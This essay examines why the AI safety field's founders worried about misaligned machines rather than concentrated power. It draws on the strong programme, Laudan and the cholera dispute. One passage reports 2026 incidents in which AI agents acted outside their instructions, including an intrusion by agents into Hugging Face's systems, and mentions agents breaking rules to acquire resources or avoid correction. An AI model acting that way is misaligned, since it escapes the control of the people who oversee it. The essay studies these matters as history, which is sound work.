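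Most of the evidence in her New York Times essay concerns harm already under way. ProPublica had investigated software that estimates whether a defendant will commit further crimes. Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged as high risk, and white defendants were twice as likely as black defendants to be wrongly flagged as low risk. The company kept its formulas secret, so judges could do little to find out why. This is good evidence that AI was hurting people unlike the founders, but it doesn't show how the founders came by their fears, so Crawford was right to include the word "perhaps".

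The founders' demographic make-up is weaker evidence than it looks, because well-off white men were also common in the professions the founders came from, and most well-off white men with technical training did not worry about superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of the founders fitted that description and so did 80 per cent of everyone in those professions. Someone who fitted it would then be only an eighth more likely to be a founder than the average member of those professions.

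We can also look at the reasons that worried people give. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Asked by an interviewer about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once we are all extinct these other issues "cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Rolling Stone* that he thought the possibility of digital intelligence replacing us as "the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Both men appeal to the number of people at stake, a reason anybody could share. Crawford could reply that people first notice the catastrophes that would include them and find the general reason afterwards. That may be so, but the general reason alone cannot establish it.

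Silva's own study goes further than most of this literature because Silva stated in advance which results would count against it. It starts from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought takes the white, middle-class man to stand for humanity as a whole. If AI safety inherited that habit, we would expect its researchers to treat racial harm as a bias problem rather than a safety problem. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers, but only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. About 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

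Part of that gap comes from how Silva sorted the papers. Silva gave each paper one main class, and defined ethics to include discrimination and safety to include misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A paper on racist policing software would therefore count as ethics even if its writers thought of it as safety work. But the sorting can't as easily explain another of Silva's findings, that of 254 papers that focused on race, in any class, only 3 described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. So the boundary that Crawford complained about in 2016 was still there a decade later, though papers from the 2020s can't show who drew it or why.

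Crawford's explanation also fits the neglect of discrimination better than the neglect of power concentration. A ruler with obedient drones would endanger affluent white men too, and might seize their property first. To explain why they paid this threat little attention, we must also assume that they trusted the people likely to control AI or expected to be among them.

### Imagining a machine that behaves like a startup

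The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thought that the founders' circumstances had shaped their imagination. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from an example of Musk's, in which an AI told to pick strawberries improves itself and decides that the best way to get more of them is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd but many technologists do not, and he suggested that they are used to companies that behave like this. A startup tries to grow exponentially, wipe out its competitors and become a monopoly. In his view, corporations also lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea, because capitalism does not reward the people in charge for using their own insight.

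Chiang argued that a superintelligence might just as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician devoted to theorems nobody else can follow, but that when Silicon Valley tried to imagine one, it came up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". He accepted that the fears were probably genuine, but he was far more concerned about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. His essay is more relevant to the neglect of power concentration than Crawford's because he claimed, in effect, that rich technologists had seen the right danger but blamed the wrong culprit.

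Chiang's evidence is that the AI the founders imagined resembles a company, and this resemblance could have another source. Economists model a firm as a maximiser of profit, and the founders modelled an AI as a maximiser of expected utility. The similar mathematics would make the two look alike even if the founders had no financial interest in companies. But the mathematics does not explain everything in the strawberry story. The axioms of expected utility do not determine whether an agent wants a few strawberries or a planet covered in them, and unlimited appetite is the kind of assumption someone might pick up from startup culture. If projection influenced the founding of the field, it probably did so through this assumption.

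The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in 2018 with a post on his blog, Slate Star Codex, titled *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations and superintelligent AIs would resemble each other, since both are what he called optimisation processes, which, like evolution, pursue one thing and ignore the rest of what people value. But he denied that this was a reason to doubt the danger from AI, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants is no reason to think fusion power will never exist.

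Alexander then attacked the method, arguing that one can find resemblances between any theory and the people who hold it. He offered two mock explanations to show how easy this is. In the first, Einstein imagined stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists like him help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities. In the second, the scientists who discovered chain reactions were themselves living through one, from a letter to President Roosevelt to the destruction of two Japanese cities. Alexander's clinical experience also made him wary of such explanations. He had seen amateur therapists explain away a patient's fears about her husband as projection, only to learn that the husband was abusing the children.

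This part of the reply is sound. Since people can find such likenesses in any theory, finding one here doesn't confirm Chiang's explanation. His guess might still be true despite his poor evidence, and we can look for better evidence in who took up the worry and when.

Alexander answered this too, writing that the worry came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, rather than from Silicon Valley, and that the technology industry got interested later. The origin could be placed even earlier. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, a mathematician in Massachusetts, warned that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines became more efficient. This chronology is also evidence against a more recent version of Chiang's complaint, Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which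 traces the story to "particular corridors of power" and its loudest prophets to the companies that build AI. That may describe the 2020s, but not 2000, when Yudkowsky was a 20-year-old with a website.

Alexander was less accurate in writing that philosophers like David Chalmers and scientists like Stephen Hawking endorsed the worry before any Silicon Valley tycoon did. Thiel was funding the Singularity Summit in 2006, four years before Chalmers published his paper on the singularity and eight before Hawking's best-known warnings. Silicon Valley was therefore involved in the field's early growth, if not in its conception. Thiel may not have shared the worry, since plenty of people at those summits were looking forward to the singularity. Alexander is also on the list of eleven founders, so he knew the early community firsthand and had some reason to defend it.

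His reply therefore refutes projection as an explanation of how the worry began, though projection may still explain why it caught on among investors and engineers. The reply doesn't weaken Crawford's argument, because philosophers in Oxford can be as affluent and white as those in California. It also doesn't weaken explanations based on ideology, friendship or funding, since people in Chicago and Oxford could read the same mailing list.

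### A belief about the future that came first

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, argued in 2022 that the ideology of effective altruism was now driving the research agenda in AI. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and calculation, how to do the most good with their money and careers. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru describes them as "an overwhelmingly white male group" based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, and writes that their ideology is causing a race to build harmful systems, ironically in the name of safety.

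Her description mixes the members' race and sex, where they live, their beliefs and their influence. Only the beliefs amount to an ideological explanation. Effective altruism took shape around 2010, after Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both founded their institutes, so it cannot explain how the field began. At most it could explain how the agenda spread.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced this lineage further back in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to change the human condition, singularitarians expect machines to transform the world suddenly, and longtermists think people in the distant future should weigh very heavily in our decisions now. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and a vision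 of utopia, and that their ideas about intelligence descend from early twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that this utopian vision drives the attempt to build artificial general intelligence, an AI that could match people across most tasks.

The chronology fits much better. Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, places both Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the active Extropians of the 1990s. In a conversation published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres added that Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres also pointed to an old message from Bostrom to the Extropians' list that contained a racial slur and for which he apologised in 2023. The message is evidence of the company he kept and of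 what members felt able to write there, but not of why he came to fear misaligned machines.

The Extropian background could explain why the field worried about the machine rather than its owner. Someone who already believes that software will one day improve itself until no human can follow what it is doing will think that who owns it matters only at the start. A political scientist who expects AI to advance slowly, and to stay under the control of whoever pays to run it, will be more interested in the owner. Both could accept every axiom of rational-agent theory, so the theory alone doesn't explain why the field focused on the machine.

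The first of three difficulties is that the explanation covers too much. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres uses the TESCREAL bundle to explain both why investors pour billions of dollars into powerful AI and why the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in building it. If both groups share these beliefs, the beliefs cannot explain why the groups disagree. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative at all, which goes too far if the aim is only to establish who was talking to whom in 1996.

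The belief also gives no reason to neglect power concentration. Longtermists care about the distant future, which a tyranny made permanent by AI would ruin. Extropians tended to be libertarians, who would be expected to worry more than most people about an all-powerful state. If anything, an ideological explanation should lead us to expect the founders to have written more about dictators than they did.

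This explanation may not be externalist at all, since an expectation about how fast machines will improve is an idea, not a social circumstance. The expectation might even be right. A defender of the formal lineage could add it to the list of premises and keep the internalist explanation.

### Friends, forums and jobs

Silva, following Ahmed and colleagues (2024), describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group whose members share both values and methods for producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues use an imaginary student to illustrate how people join. She studies computer science, worries about its ethics and joins a campus club, where she reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds forums that debate the future of AI. Discussions there about how to do the most good persuade her to work on AI risk. She takes a job building language models, and in the evenings she reads papers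 on the same forums about making such models safer.

Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where this culture forms: web forums and careers advice, attempts to forecast AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge support each other. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is near can give a student a reason to change career, and a prize for the best work on misalignment can show newcomers which problem the existing members want solved. Members can then move into companies, universities and governments and bring this priority with them.

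This account convincingly explains how an agenda lasts. It explains less about why the agenda was misalignment, since a community concerned with monopoly or state surveillance could have used forums, forecasts and prizes in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in depth without comparing it with others, so they cannot say whether its habits are unusual; physicists, for example, also advise students on careers and award prizes.

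AI safety is unusually distant from universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and so shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Outsiders' objections are slow to reach such a field. For example, a political scientist who thought it had overlooked her subject could not say so as a reviewer if nobody sent her the papers.

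In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how separate safety researchers are from those who work on AI ethics, which deals with discrimination, accountability and other present harms. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and then a language model, which left 6,442 relevant papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list, and each author by his or her papers. Then they drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked co-authors.

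Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same community. Five per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two communities, so losing a few people could nearly cut them off from each other. When the researchers shuffled the labels or rewired the connections at random, the communities were less separated.

These figures probably exaggerate the social divide. Authors are labelled by the keywords in their papers, so people who write a paper together will often get the same label automatically. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it also breaks the link between authors and their own papers. And 51 per cent of the authors in the network had used vocabulary from both lists. More important here, we cannot tell from the separation what caused it. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the camps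 keep apart because they disagree about risk, evidence and moral priorities, which would mean that the ideas shaped the networks.

Interviews are better for finding out which came first. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) combines separate studies of three causes that effective altruists support: tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. For the AI study, Taillandier conducted 46 interviews between 2016 and 2021 with effective altruists, transhumanists and students of existential risk in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, and later added 15 more. One graduate student in computer science said he had at first rejected the arguments for AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He said he changed his mind because of population ethics, the branch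 of moral philosophy that deals with the value of future people's lives.

His case is awkward for both explanations. He knew the technology and was not worried by it, so his training did not lead him to the concern. He came to it through a moral argument rather than through Omohundro's or Bostrom's reasoning about agents. Yet he gives an argument as his reason, not a friend or a grant. People tend to remember their changes of mind as the result of arguments, so it would help to know who gave him the book.

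Taillandier and colleagues also cite surveys of effective altruists. Most are white men between 25 and 34, more than 90 per cent have a higher-education degree, and a fifth attended one of the world's top 20 universities. They are mostly on the left or centre-left, and 46 per cent are vegan. Their demographics and education fit Crawford's account, but their politics and veganism are hard to reconcile with Chiang's ruthless monopolists.

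### What insiders say about their founders

Members of the field have offered less hostile externalist explanations. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the AI safety community concentrates more than most movements on elites with similar motives. He attributed this to the field's youth, the abstractness of the risks and, in part, a founder effect. In biology, a founder effect occurs when, for example, a few birds colonise an island and their descendants inherit their peculiarities, even those that are rare on the mainland and useless on the island. Similarly, AI safety's culture would resemble its first members because they were there first.

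In explaining the community's culture, Ngo argued that it tends to act in ways that increase its own power. Its members raise a great deal of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and favour people who already worry about AI risk when giving out jobs and grants. He did not accuse them of selfishness, and he recommended more work on preventing power from becoming too concentrated. His argument could be extended to the community's choice of research problems. People who hope to save the world by getting trustworthy colleagues into powerful positions will be slow to ask whether anyone should hold that much power. This would directly explain the neglect of power concentration, which Crawford's and Gebru's explanations do not. It is only a conjecture so far, and supporting it would require finding members who set the subject aside for that reason.

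Insiders have also wondered why students, rather than established scientists, founded the field. Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and science fiction writer, published an essay on the coming singularity in 1993 that contained many of the relevant ideas, but he did not join the early mailing lists. A participant in one online discussion of this puzzle had read Vinge's fiction as a first-year student in 1994 and begun to worry about an AI takeover, but had assumed that plenty of smarter people would deal with it and gone into cryptography.

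Someone suggested in reply that young people and outsiders usually start new fields, because older scientists have more to lose and existing ways of thinking have shaped them more. The participant was not persuaded, because established researchers founded cryptography, game theory, decision theory and the theory of computation, though all of these were narrower and more mathematical than AI safety at the start. Perhaps founding AI safety needed a rare combination of circumstances.

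A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues in an interview that a better person might spend more time on AI safety, but that if he did so he would lose his funding and could not support as many students. His account makes the suggestion about older scientists more plausible. Yudkowsky had no students to support and no reputation among computer scientists to lose. The absence of these obstacles is a strong social cause, and it explains why someone like Yudkowsky was free to take up an unfashionable danger. But it doesn't explain which danger he chose, because he would have been just as free to take up dictatorship.

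### What the donors paid for

The professor's remark also counts against the simplest funding explanation, that researchers worried about misalignment because somebody paid them to. When he was making that choice, the money in computer science was elsewhere.

Taillandier and colleagues describe a donor, Holden Karnofsky, who needed years of persuasion. Karnofsky, who had worked in hedge funds before co-founding the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in 2011 why he would not recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute. He agreed with many of its most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten human survival. But he knew little about AI research, and few of the people who should know more had endorsed the institute. He changed his mind in 2015, after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. By then he had concluded that no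 academic field contained the relevant experts, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

This sequence matters because it shows how a founder's choice of problem could become a whole field's. Karnofsky looked for experts and found the people who had started early. Their agenda then defined what expertise in the subject was, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation he ran, paid for more of it. Musk gave $10 million for research on AI risk at about the same time. Between 2016 and 2023, according to Taillandier and colleagues, Open Philanthropy gave more than $270 million to AI research with a focus on safety, including $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and $14 million to MIRI. (They also report $211 million for one centre at Berkeley. That is probably a mistake, since it would be more than three quarters of the total.)

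Concern about AI risk predated the funding, but the funding came early enough to determine which of several possible fields grew. A better test of its influence than funding totals is whether research topics changed when the sources of money later did.

The donors' method of choosing causes may have unintentionally kept power concentration off the agenda. Effective altruists rank causes by importance, by how far extra effort could solve them, and by neglectedness, meaning how little others are already doing. Karnofsky's organisations rated AI safety very high on importance and neglectedness. A donor who applied the same test to dictatorship and monopoly would find law schools, newspapers and competition authorities already at work on them, and might reasonably fund something else. This reasoning applies the internalist's best reply to grant-making, and it has the same weakness, since it takes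 no account of obedient machines.

The suspicious reading is that the donors preferred not to look at the power of technology companies and their owners. Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, one of the three companies whose power worried Chiang. Thiel was Facebook's first outside investor, and Musk owned companies that were building AI. None of them would have had to reject a proposal, since researchers who wanted grants could guess that work on the political power of technology billionaires would be hard to get funded. This kind of influence leaves no rejection letters, and the critics would have a much stronger case if they could produce one.

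## Whether the truth of a worry helps explain why people took it up

Someone who thinks the founders were right about misaligned machines may consider the donors and mailing lists irrelevant to why they worried. On this view, the founders worried because the danger was real, and only a mistaken worry would need a social history. The sociologists of the strong programme rejected the idea that true and mistaken beliefs need different kinds of explanation, and the American philosopher Larry Laudan defended a version of it against them.

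### Bloor's four tenets

David Bloor set out the strong programme in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He thought sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes, as physiologists explain both healthy and sick bodies.

A dispute about cholera in Victorian London shows what his four tenets require. John Snow, a doctor who specialised in anaesthetics, argued from 1849 that people caught the disease by swallowing something in dirty water. William Farr, the leading medical statistician, blamed foul air, as most sanitary reformers did.

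- Causality: the sociologist looks for the conditions that bring a belief about. Social conditions are only some of these, so the causes of Farr's belief could include his tables of deaths as well as his ties to the reformers.
- Impartiality: true and false beliefs both need explaining, and so do rational and irrational ones, and successes and failures. Snow turned out to be right, but a historian still has to ask how he came to think so.
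- Symmetry: the same types of cause should explain both sides. If Farr's position matters, so does Snow's. Snow gave people ether and chloroform for a living, and his knowledge of how vapours behave made him doubt that a thinly spread gas could cause an epidemic. Farr's evidence matters as much as Snow's, too. His tables showed that death rates fell with height above the Thames, as one would expect if the poison hung in the air near the river.
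- Reflexivity: sociologists must be able to explain their own beliefs by the same rules.

Bloor was willing to follow the last of these. *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte 2007) records his account of how the programme began. Edinburgh University had set up a small unit to teach science students about science and society, and it hired Bloor, Barry Barnes and Steven Shapin when they were about 24. All three had scientific habits of mind. Barnes had been a research chemist and Shapin a biologist, and Bloor had studied mathematics and experimental psychology. David Edge, the former radio astronomer who hired them, probably picked people who thought as he did. Bloor said that a philosopher, a sociologist and a historian with more humanistic interests might have produced something totally different. This account explains the strong programme by its founders' position, and Bloor did not think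 it discredited his work.

Bloor told Briatte that he asked for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, which presupposes that some are true and others false. Critics often took symmetry to mean that all beliefs are equally good. Bloor also rejected as "completely indefensible" the idea that, on his view, evidence does not influence scientists. Shapin (1995) likewise points out in *Here and Everywhere* that someone can use the same methods to study why people found two beliefs credible without thinking the beliefs equally true.

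### Laudan's rule and the exchange of 1981

Laudan had proposed the opposite rule, which he called the arationality assumption, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Under this rule, sociologists may explain a belief if and only if its rational merits do not explain it. A historian following it would explain Snow's belief by his reasons, which were that cholera attacked the gut, not the lungs, and that deaths clustered among people who drank from the same supply. The historian would turn to Snow's career only if these reasons were too weak to account for his belief.

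Laudan and Bloor debated this in the journal *Philosophy of the Social Sciences* in 1981. Laudan objected that Bloor had caricatured philosophers by suggesting that they thought rational beliefs had no causes. Reasoning is itself a cause, he argued, so a causal explanation need not be sociological. He also divided the symmetry principle into three claims, about true and false beliefs, rational and irrational beliefs, and successful and unsuccessful ones. He largely accepted the claim about truth, since he did not think we can establish that a scientific theory is true. But he rejected the claim about rationality, because weighing the evidence for a belief is a different process from picking it up without thinking, and he thought different processes should be explained differently.

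Bloor wrote that these objections called for a counter-attack more than a defence. *A Tension in the Strong Program* (Shahryari 2021) reconstructs his argument from this reply and other works. Any body of evidence is compatible with several theories, and a fact is evidence for a theory only if one makes certain assumptions. In Farr's tables, for example, the low-lying districts had the most deaths, which fitted the theory of foul air, but Snow argued that they also had the dirtiest water. The numbers alone could not settle the question. A scientist might choose the simpler theory, but that leaves unexplained why scientists value simplicity and how they agree on which theory is simpler. Bloor attributed both to their training and the consensus of their community.

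Bloor's argument succeeds against anyone who treats reasons as self-explanatory. He was also right to distrust historians who evaluate a belief before explaining it, because the causes they then find will "reflect the pattern of these evaluations".

Laudan's side is right that weighing evidence is a distinctive way of arriving at a belief. Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, defends a similar view, although she agrees with Bloor about much else. She accepts that standards of rationality come from societies, just as table manners do, but argues that people who have absorbed those standards sometimes believe something only because it meets them. She asks whether a commitment to such a standard is the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. Bloor and Barnes never classified causes in a way that would answer her, so it is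 unclear what "the same types of cause" rules out.

Shahryari finds another difficulty. Bloor held that rational causes are a kind of social cause. If so, a historian who explains Snow's belief by his reasons and Farr's by his social ties has used the same type of cause for both, and Bloor has no grounds to object.

A more modest form of symmetry avoids these problems. The historian asks the same questions about both sides, counts arguments and evidence as possible causes along with training, friends and money, and uses the documents to work out which made a difference. The answers may be quite different for the two sides.

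### Which rule suits AI safety

A historian who followed Laudan's rule would first ask whether the founders had good reasons for their worry, which is still in dispute. A reader persuaded by Bostrom's argument would explain the worry by the founders' reasoning, while a reader persuaded by Bales's objections might look for a social explanation, even though both had read the same documents. Laudan could fairly reply that the historian should judge the founders by what they knew at the time, since a person can reason well and still be wrong.

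Worse, in this case the rule bars historians from considering friends and funders once the reasons look good enough. Historians then credit the reasons without testing for confounding by those social and financial influences.

Many people also had the same reasons and acted differently. The first-year student who worried about an AI takeover in 1994 still went into cryptography. He believed in the danger, so the merits of the belief can't explain his choice. To explain it, one would have to know what he had to lose, whom he knew and what other work was open to him.

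Externalists have to follow the symmetrical approach too. If they say the founders neglected power concentration because they were comfortable with the people who held power, they need to look at the position of those who did write about it. They also have to consider whether some founders had thought about power concentration and found the case for working on misalignment stronger.

### The incidents of 2026

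In 2026, AI agents acted outside their instructions in several incidents, including a July intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Supporters of AI safety can now point to these events as well as to arguments. If the field's founders predicted such incidents, perhaps that explains why they worried about them.

The truth of a worry can't by itself explain why people took it up, because they took it up before the events that bore it out. Suppose two worlds share the same history up to 2003, when Bostrom published his paperclip example. In one, AI agents act outside their instructions in 2026. In the other, companies make different decisions in the 2010s and nothing of the kind happens. Every book, friendship and donation that led the founders to their worry exists in both worlds. Whatever explains their choice in one also explains it in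 the other, so the 2026 incidents are not part of the explanation.

A defender could answer that the incidents matter only as signs of an older fact. Perhaps it was as true in 2003 as in 2026 that capable machines with goals of their own are liable to escape control. The cholera case shows how such a fact could have an effect. Robert Koch announced in 1884 that he had found the bacterium responsible for the disease, including in a water tank in Calcutta. His discovery can't explain why Snow blamed the water 35 years earlier. But something in the water had been killing people in Snow's London, and their deaths were his evidence. The same fact helps explain both Snow's belief and Koch's discovery.

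The founders of AI safety had no equivalent of the cholera deaths that John Snow studied. Nobody in 2003 had built a machine capable enough to escape its makers' control, so the danger itself could not have given them examples. They had arguments about what such a machine would do. If an argument persuaded them, that argument explains their belief, and it would have persuaded them just as well if it had contained an unnoticed mistake.

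What later events can support is a claim about the founders' reliability. Perhaps their way of thinking was sensitive to real dangers, so that they would not have had this worry if there had been nothing in it. The alternative is that they would have worried anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we think the two equally likely before the incidents. If the founders were reliable, the chance of seeing such incidents by 2026 was 90 per cent. If they were not, it was still 60 per cent, since many people without any theory of rational agents expect complicated software to misbehave. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds we started with by the ratio of these chances:

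1 × (0.9 / 0.6) = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 mean a probability of 60 per cent, only a little higher than before. If the founders had instead made a prediction so specific that it had only a 10 per cent chance of coming true unless they understood the danger, the odds would be 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. So it matters a great deal whether an agent broke its instructions for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave, such as to acquire resources or avoid correction, or because somebody made an ordinary mistake in setting up a test.

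People who shared the worry helped produce the industry in which the incidents happened, if only by giving OpenAI money. This is another reason for caution, because events that a group helps bring about are weaker evidence of its foresight than events it only observes.

Even strong evidence of reliability would not decide between the formal-lineage and founders'-position explanations. Snow's profession helped him be right, since few other doctors knew as much about gases. The founders' background might have helped them in the same way, since people who spent their youth among programmers and science-fiction readers may have seen earlier than others what software could become. In that case, a social cause would have led them to a true belief.

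Even if the danger is real, that also could not explain why the founders chose it over others. Power concentration may turn out to be just as real, and if being real were enough to attract their attention, we would expect them to have taken up both.

### What a social origin does to a worry

The opposite error is to think that a worry must be false because it has a social origin. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. Snow's work with chloroform helps to explain his opinion about cholera, but it has no bearing on what was in the water. Similarly, even if Chiang is right that startup culture inspired the story of the strawberry fields, or Gebru and Torres are right to trace the founders' ideas about intelligence to eugenics, we would still have to find out whether a machine with the wrong goal would resist correction.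 Nerlich (2021), writing about a dispute over science and truth, reports a blog comment that lists Bloor's tenets. The commenter makes the same distinction, writing that symmetry is different from "debunking".

The origin of a belief matters to someone who holds it on trust. Karnofsky, for example, came to treat Bostrom and the staff of MIRI as the experts on AI risk. If he had then learned that they would have been worried however good or bad the arguments were, he should have given their opinion less weight. He would have lost a reason to believe in the danger without gaining a reason to deny it. Someone who had worked through the arguments personally would have lost much less of their reason to believe in it.

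So it matters what critics use a social explanation to show. Crawford's complaint that warnings about superintelligence were a distraction could be right no matter how dangerous superintelligence was, but it needs evidence about where money and effort went. To show that the danger is imaginary, critics would need evidence about machines, which biographical facts about the people who worry can't provide.

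### Explaining the critics

By the rule of reflexivity, the critics' beliefs have causes too. Crawford was studying the social effects of AI when she argued that they deserved more attention. Gebru had done research on bias in facial analysis software, and after her dispute with Google she set up an institute with grants from large foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. Given that history, one would expect her to regard technology companies as a danger. Chiang writes fiction, where monsters usually stand for something else, and he concluded that the monster in Silicon Valley's stories stood for capitalism.

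These explanations are as easy to invent as the ones Scott Alexander made up about Einstein, and they need the same kind of support, such as evidence of what Gebru thought about AI before she had grants or a quarrel with Google. They also don't weaken the critics' evidence, because whether software treats black defendants unfairly doesn't depend on who paid for the research.

There is better evidence that the mechanisms work on both sides. Roytburg and Miller found that ethics researchers and safety researchers both collaborate mostly within their own community. A student who joins a group that studies discrimination will learn from her colleagues which problems are worth solving, as the student in Ahmed and colleagues' example does. Though both camps are open to the same kinds of explanation, their histories may differ. A historian might find that grants steered one much more than the other.

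If defenders of AI safety use reflexivity to dismiss their critics, arguing that people with careers in AI ethics would naturally make such criticisms, the same objection would apply equally to the founders of AI safety.

Historians of science are in the same position. *The History and Philosophy of Science History* (Miller 2012) argues that institutions played a large part in splitting the subject into intellectual and social history. After the Second World War, conservatives in the West welcomed intellectual historians of science as a counterweight to the Marxism then spreading through the humanities, and universities set up programmes for them. Ideas like Koyré's dominated those programmes, and Koyré was a fervent anti-Marxist who had left Russia during the revolution. Internalism therefore owed some of its success to external causes. Miller adds that he trained as an intellectual historian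 and that his account will reflect the biases of that training.

Bloor recalled that he and Barnes wrote a defence of relativism for a collection of essays, but the editors rejected it because it was relativist. Other editors published it in 1982, and people have cited it widely since. Such decisions partly determine what readers know of a debate, both in the forums where AI safety grew up and in the journals that publish its critics.

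### What symmetry permits when the question is problem choice

The hardest part of the dispute between Laudan and Bloor concerned the content of scientific knowledge. But the question of why AI safety took up misalignment rather than power concentration is mostly about which subjects receive attention. Shapin recalls that even before the strong programme, scholars allowed that sociologists might explain such choices of subject.

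Laudan's own rule would also allow a sociological explanation. Good reasons can show that a problem is worth working on, but they seldom show that it is the only one. If the founders had good reasons to study misalignment, and equally good reasons were available for studying power concentration, their reasons do not explain why they chose misalignment, so sociologists may try to explain it.

The symmetry principle lets historians give a social explanation even where the reasons do favour one problem, but the reasons are still possible causes, so historians have to understand them. A sociologist writing in Physics World recalls giving up a study of the theory of amorphous semiconductors after about 13 interviews because he could not follow the science well enough. Similarly, someone who cannot follow the expected-utility argument cannot tell whether it persuaded the founders or was only added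 to support a view they already held.

The same article describes sociologists' rule of suspending appeals to "truth" and "the facts" in such work. Historians of cholera, who know what Koch found, will find this harder than historians of AI safety, since nobody yet knows how the most capable machines will behave.

A historian can explain Karnofsky's change of mind without knowing whether the worry was true. He already believed in the danger when he declined to recommend Yudkowsky's institute in 2011, so the belief can't account for his support four years later. Bostrom's book and the open letter came out in between. These endorsements were social events, but they were also evidence for a man who knew little about AI research. A historian can treat them as both without first deciding whether the money was well spent.

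## The Forman thesis and how historians tested it

The historian Paul Forman (1971) argued that German physicists gave up the principle of causality after the First World War partly to suit a public that had turned against science. His article is the best-examined attempt to trace a scientific idea to its social setting. Sociologists of the strong programme took it up as a model, and historians have argued over it for half a century.

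The Forman thesis claims more than the founders'-position explanation needs to. Cala Vitery and Pohl Valero (2008) point out in *Mecánica cuántica acausal socialmente determinada* that externalists such as Hessen and Merton had used society to explain which problems scientists studied, but not what they concluded. Forman thought that a hostile public had also affected physicists' conclusions about nature. Critics of AI safety mostly have to explain why its founders chose one danger over another, which should be easier. But historians still disagree about the physicists despite having thousands of their letters, which gives some idea of how much evidence a social explanation needs.

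### What causality meant and what quantum mechanics changed

Most physicists of the 1920s used "causality" to mean that everything in nature follows laws without exceptions, as the philosopher Gregor Schiemann explains in *Wer beeinflußte wen?* For example, a stone dropped from 19.6 metres always hits the ground after two seconds, if we ignore the air. In classical mechanics, the forces on an object determine how its velocity changes, so anyone who knew all the forces, and the position and velocity of every object, could in principle calculate the whole future. Van Strien (2021), in *Was physics ever deterministic?*, quotes the most famous statement of this idea, from 1814, in which the French mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence able to do this calculation for the entire universe.

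Physicists also used probabilities, but usually because they lacked information. A tossed coin seems random because nobody measures the toss closely enough to predict it.

Quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out between 1925 and 1928, uses probability differently. It describes an electron by a wave function, ψ, and an equation determines exactly how ψ changes over time. But ψ gives only the probability of finding the electron near a particular place, which is proportional to |ψ|² at that place. If we fire 10,000 identically prepared electrons at a screen, and each has a 30 per cent chance of hitting the left half, about 3,000 will land there, but the theory doesn't determine which ones.

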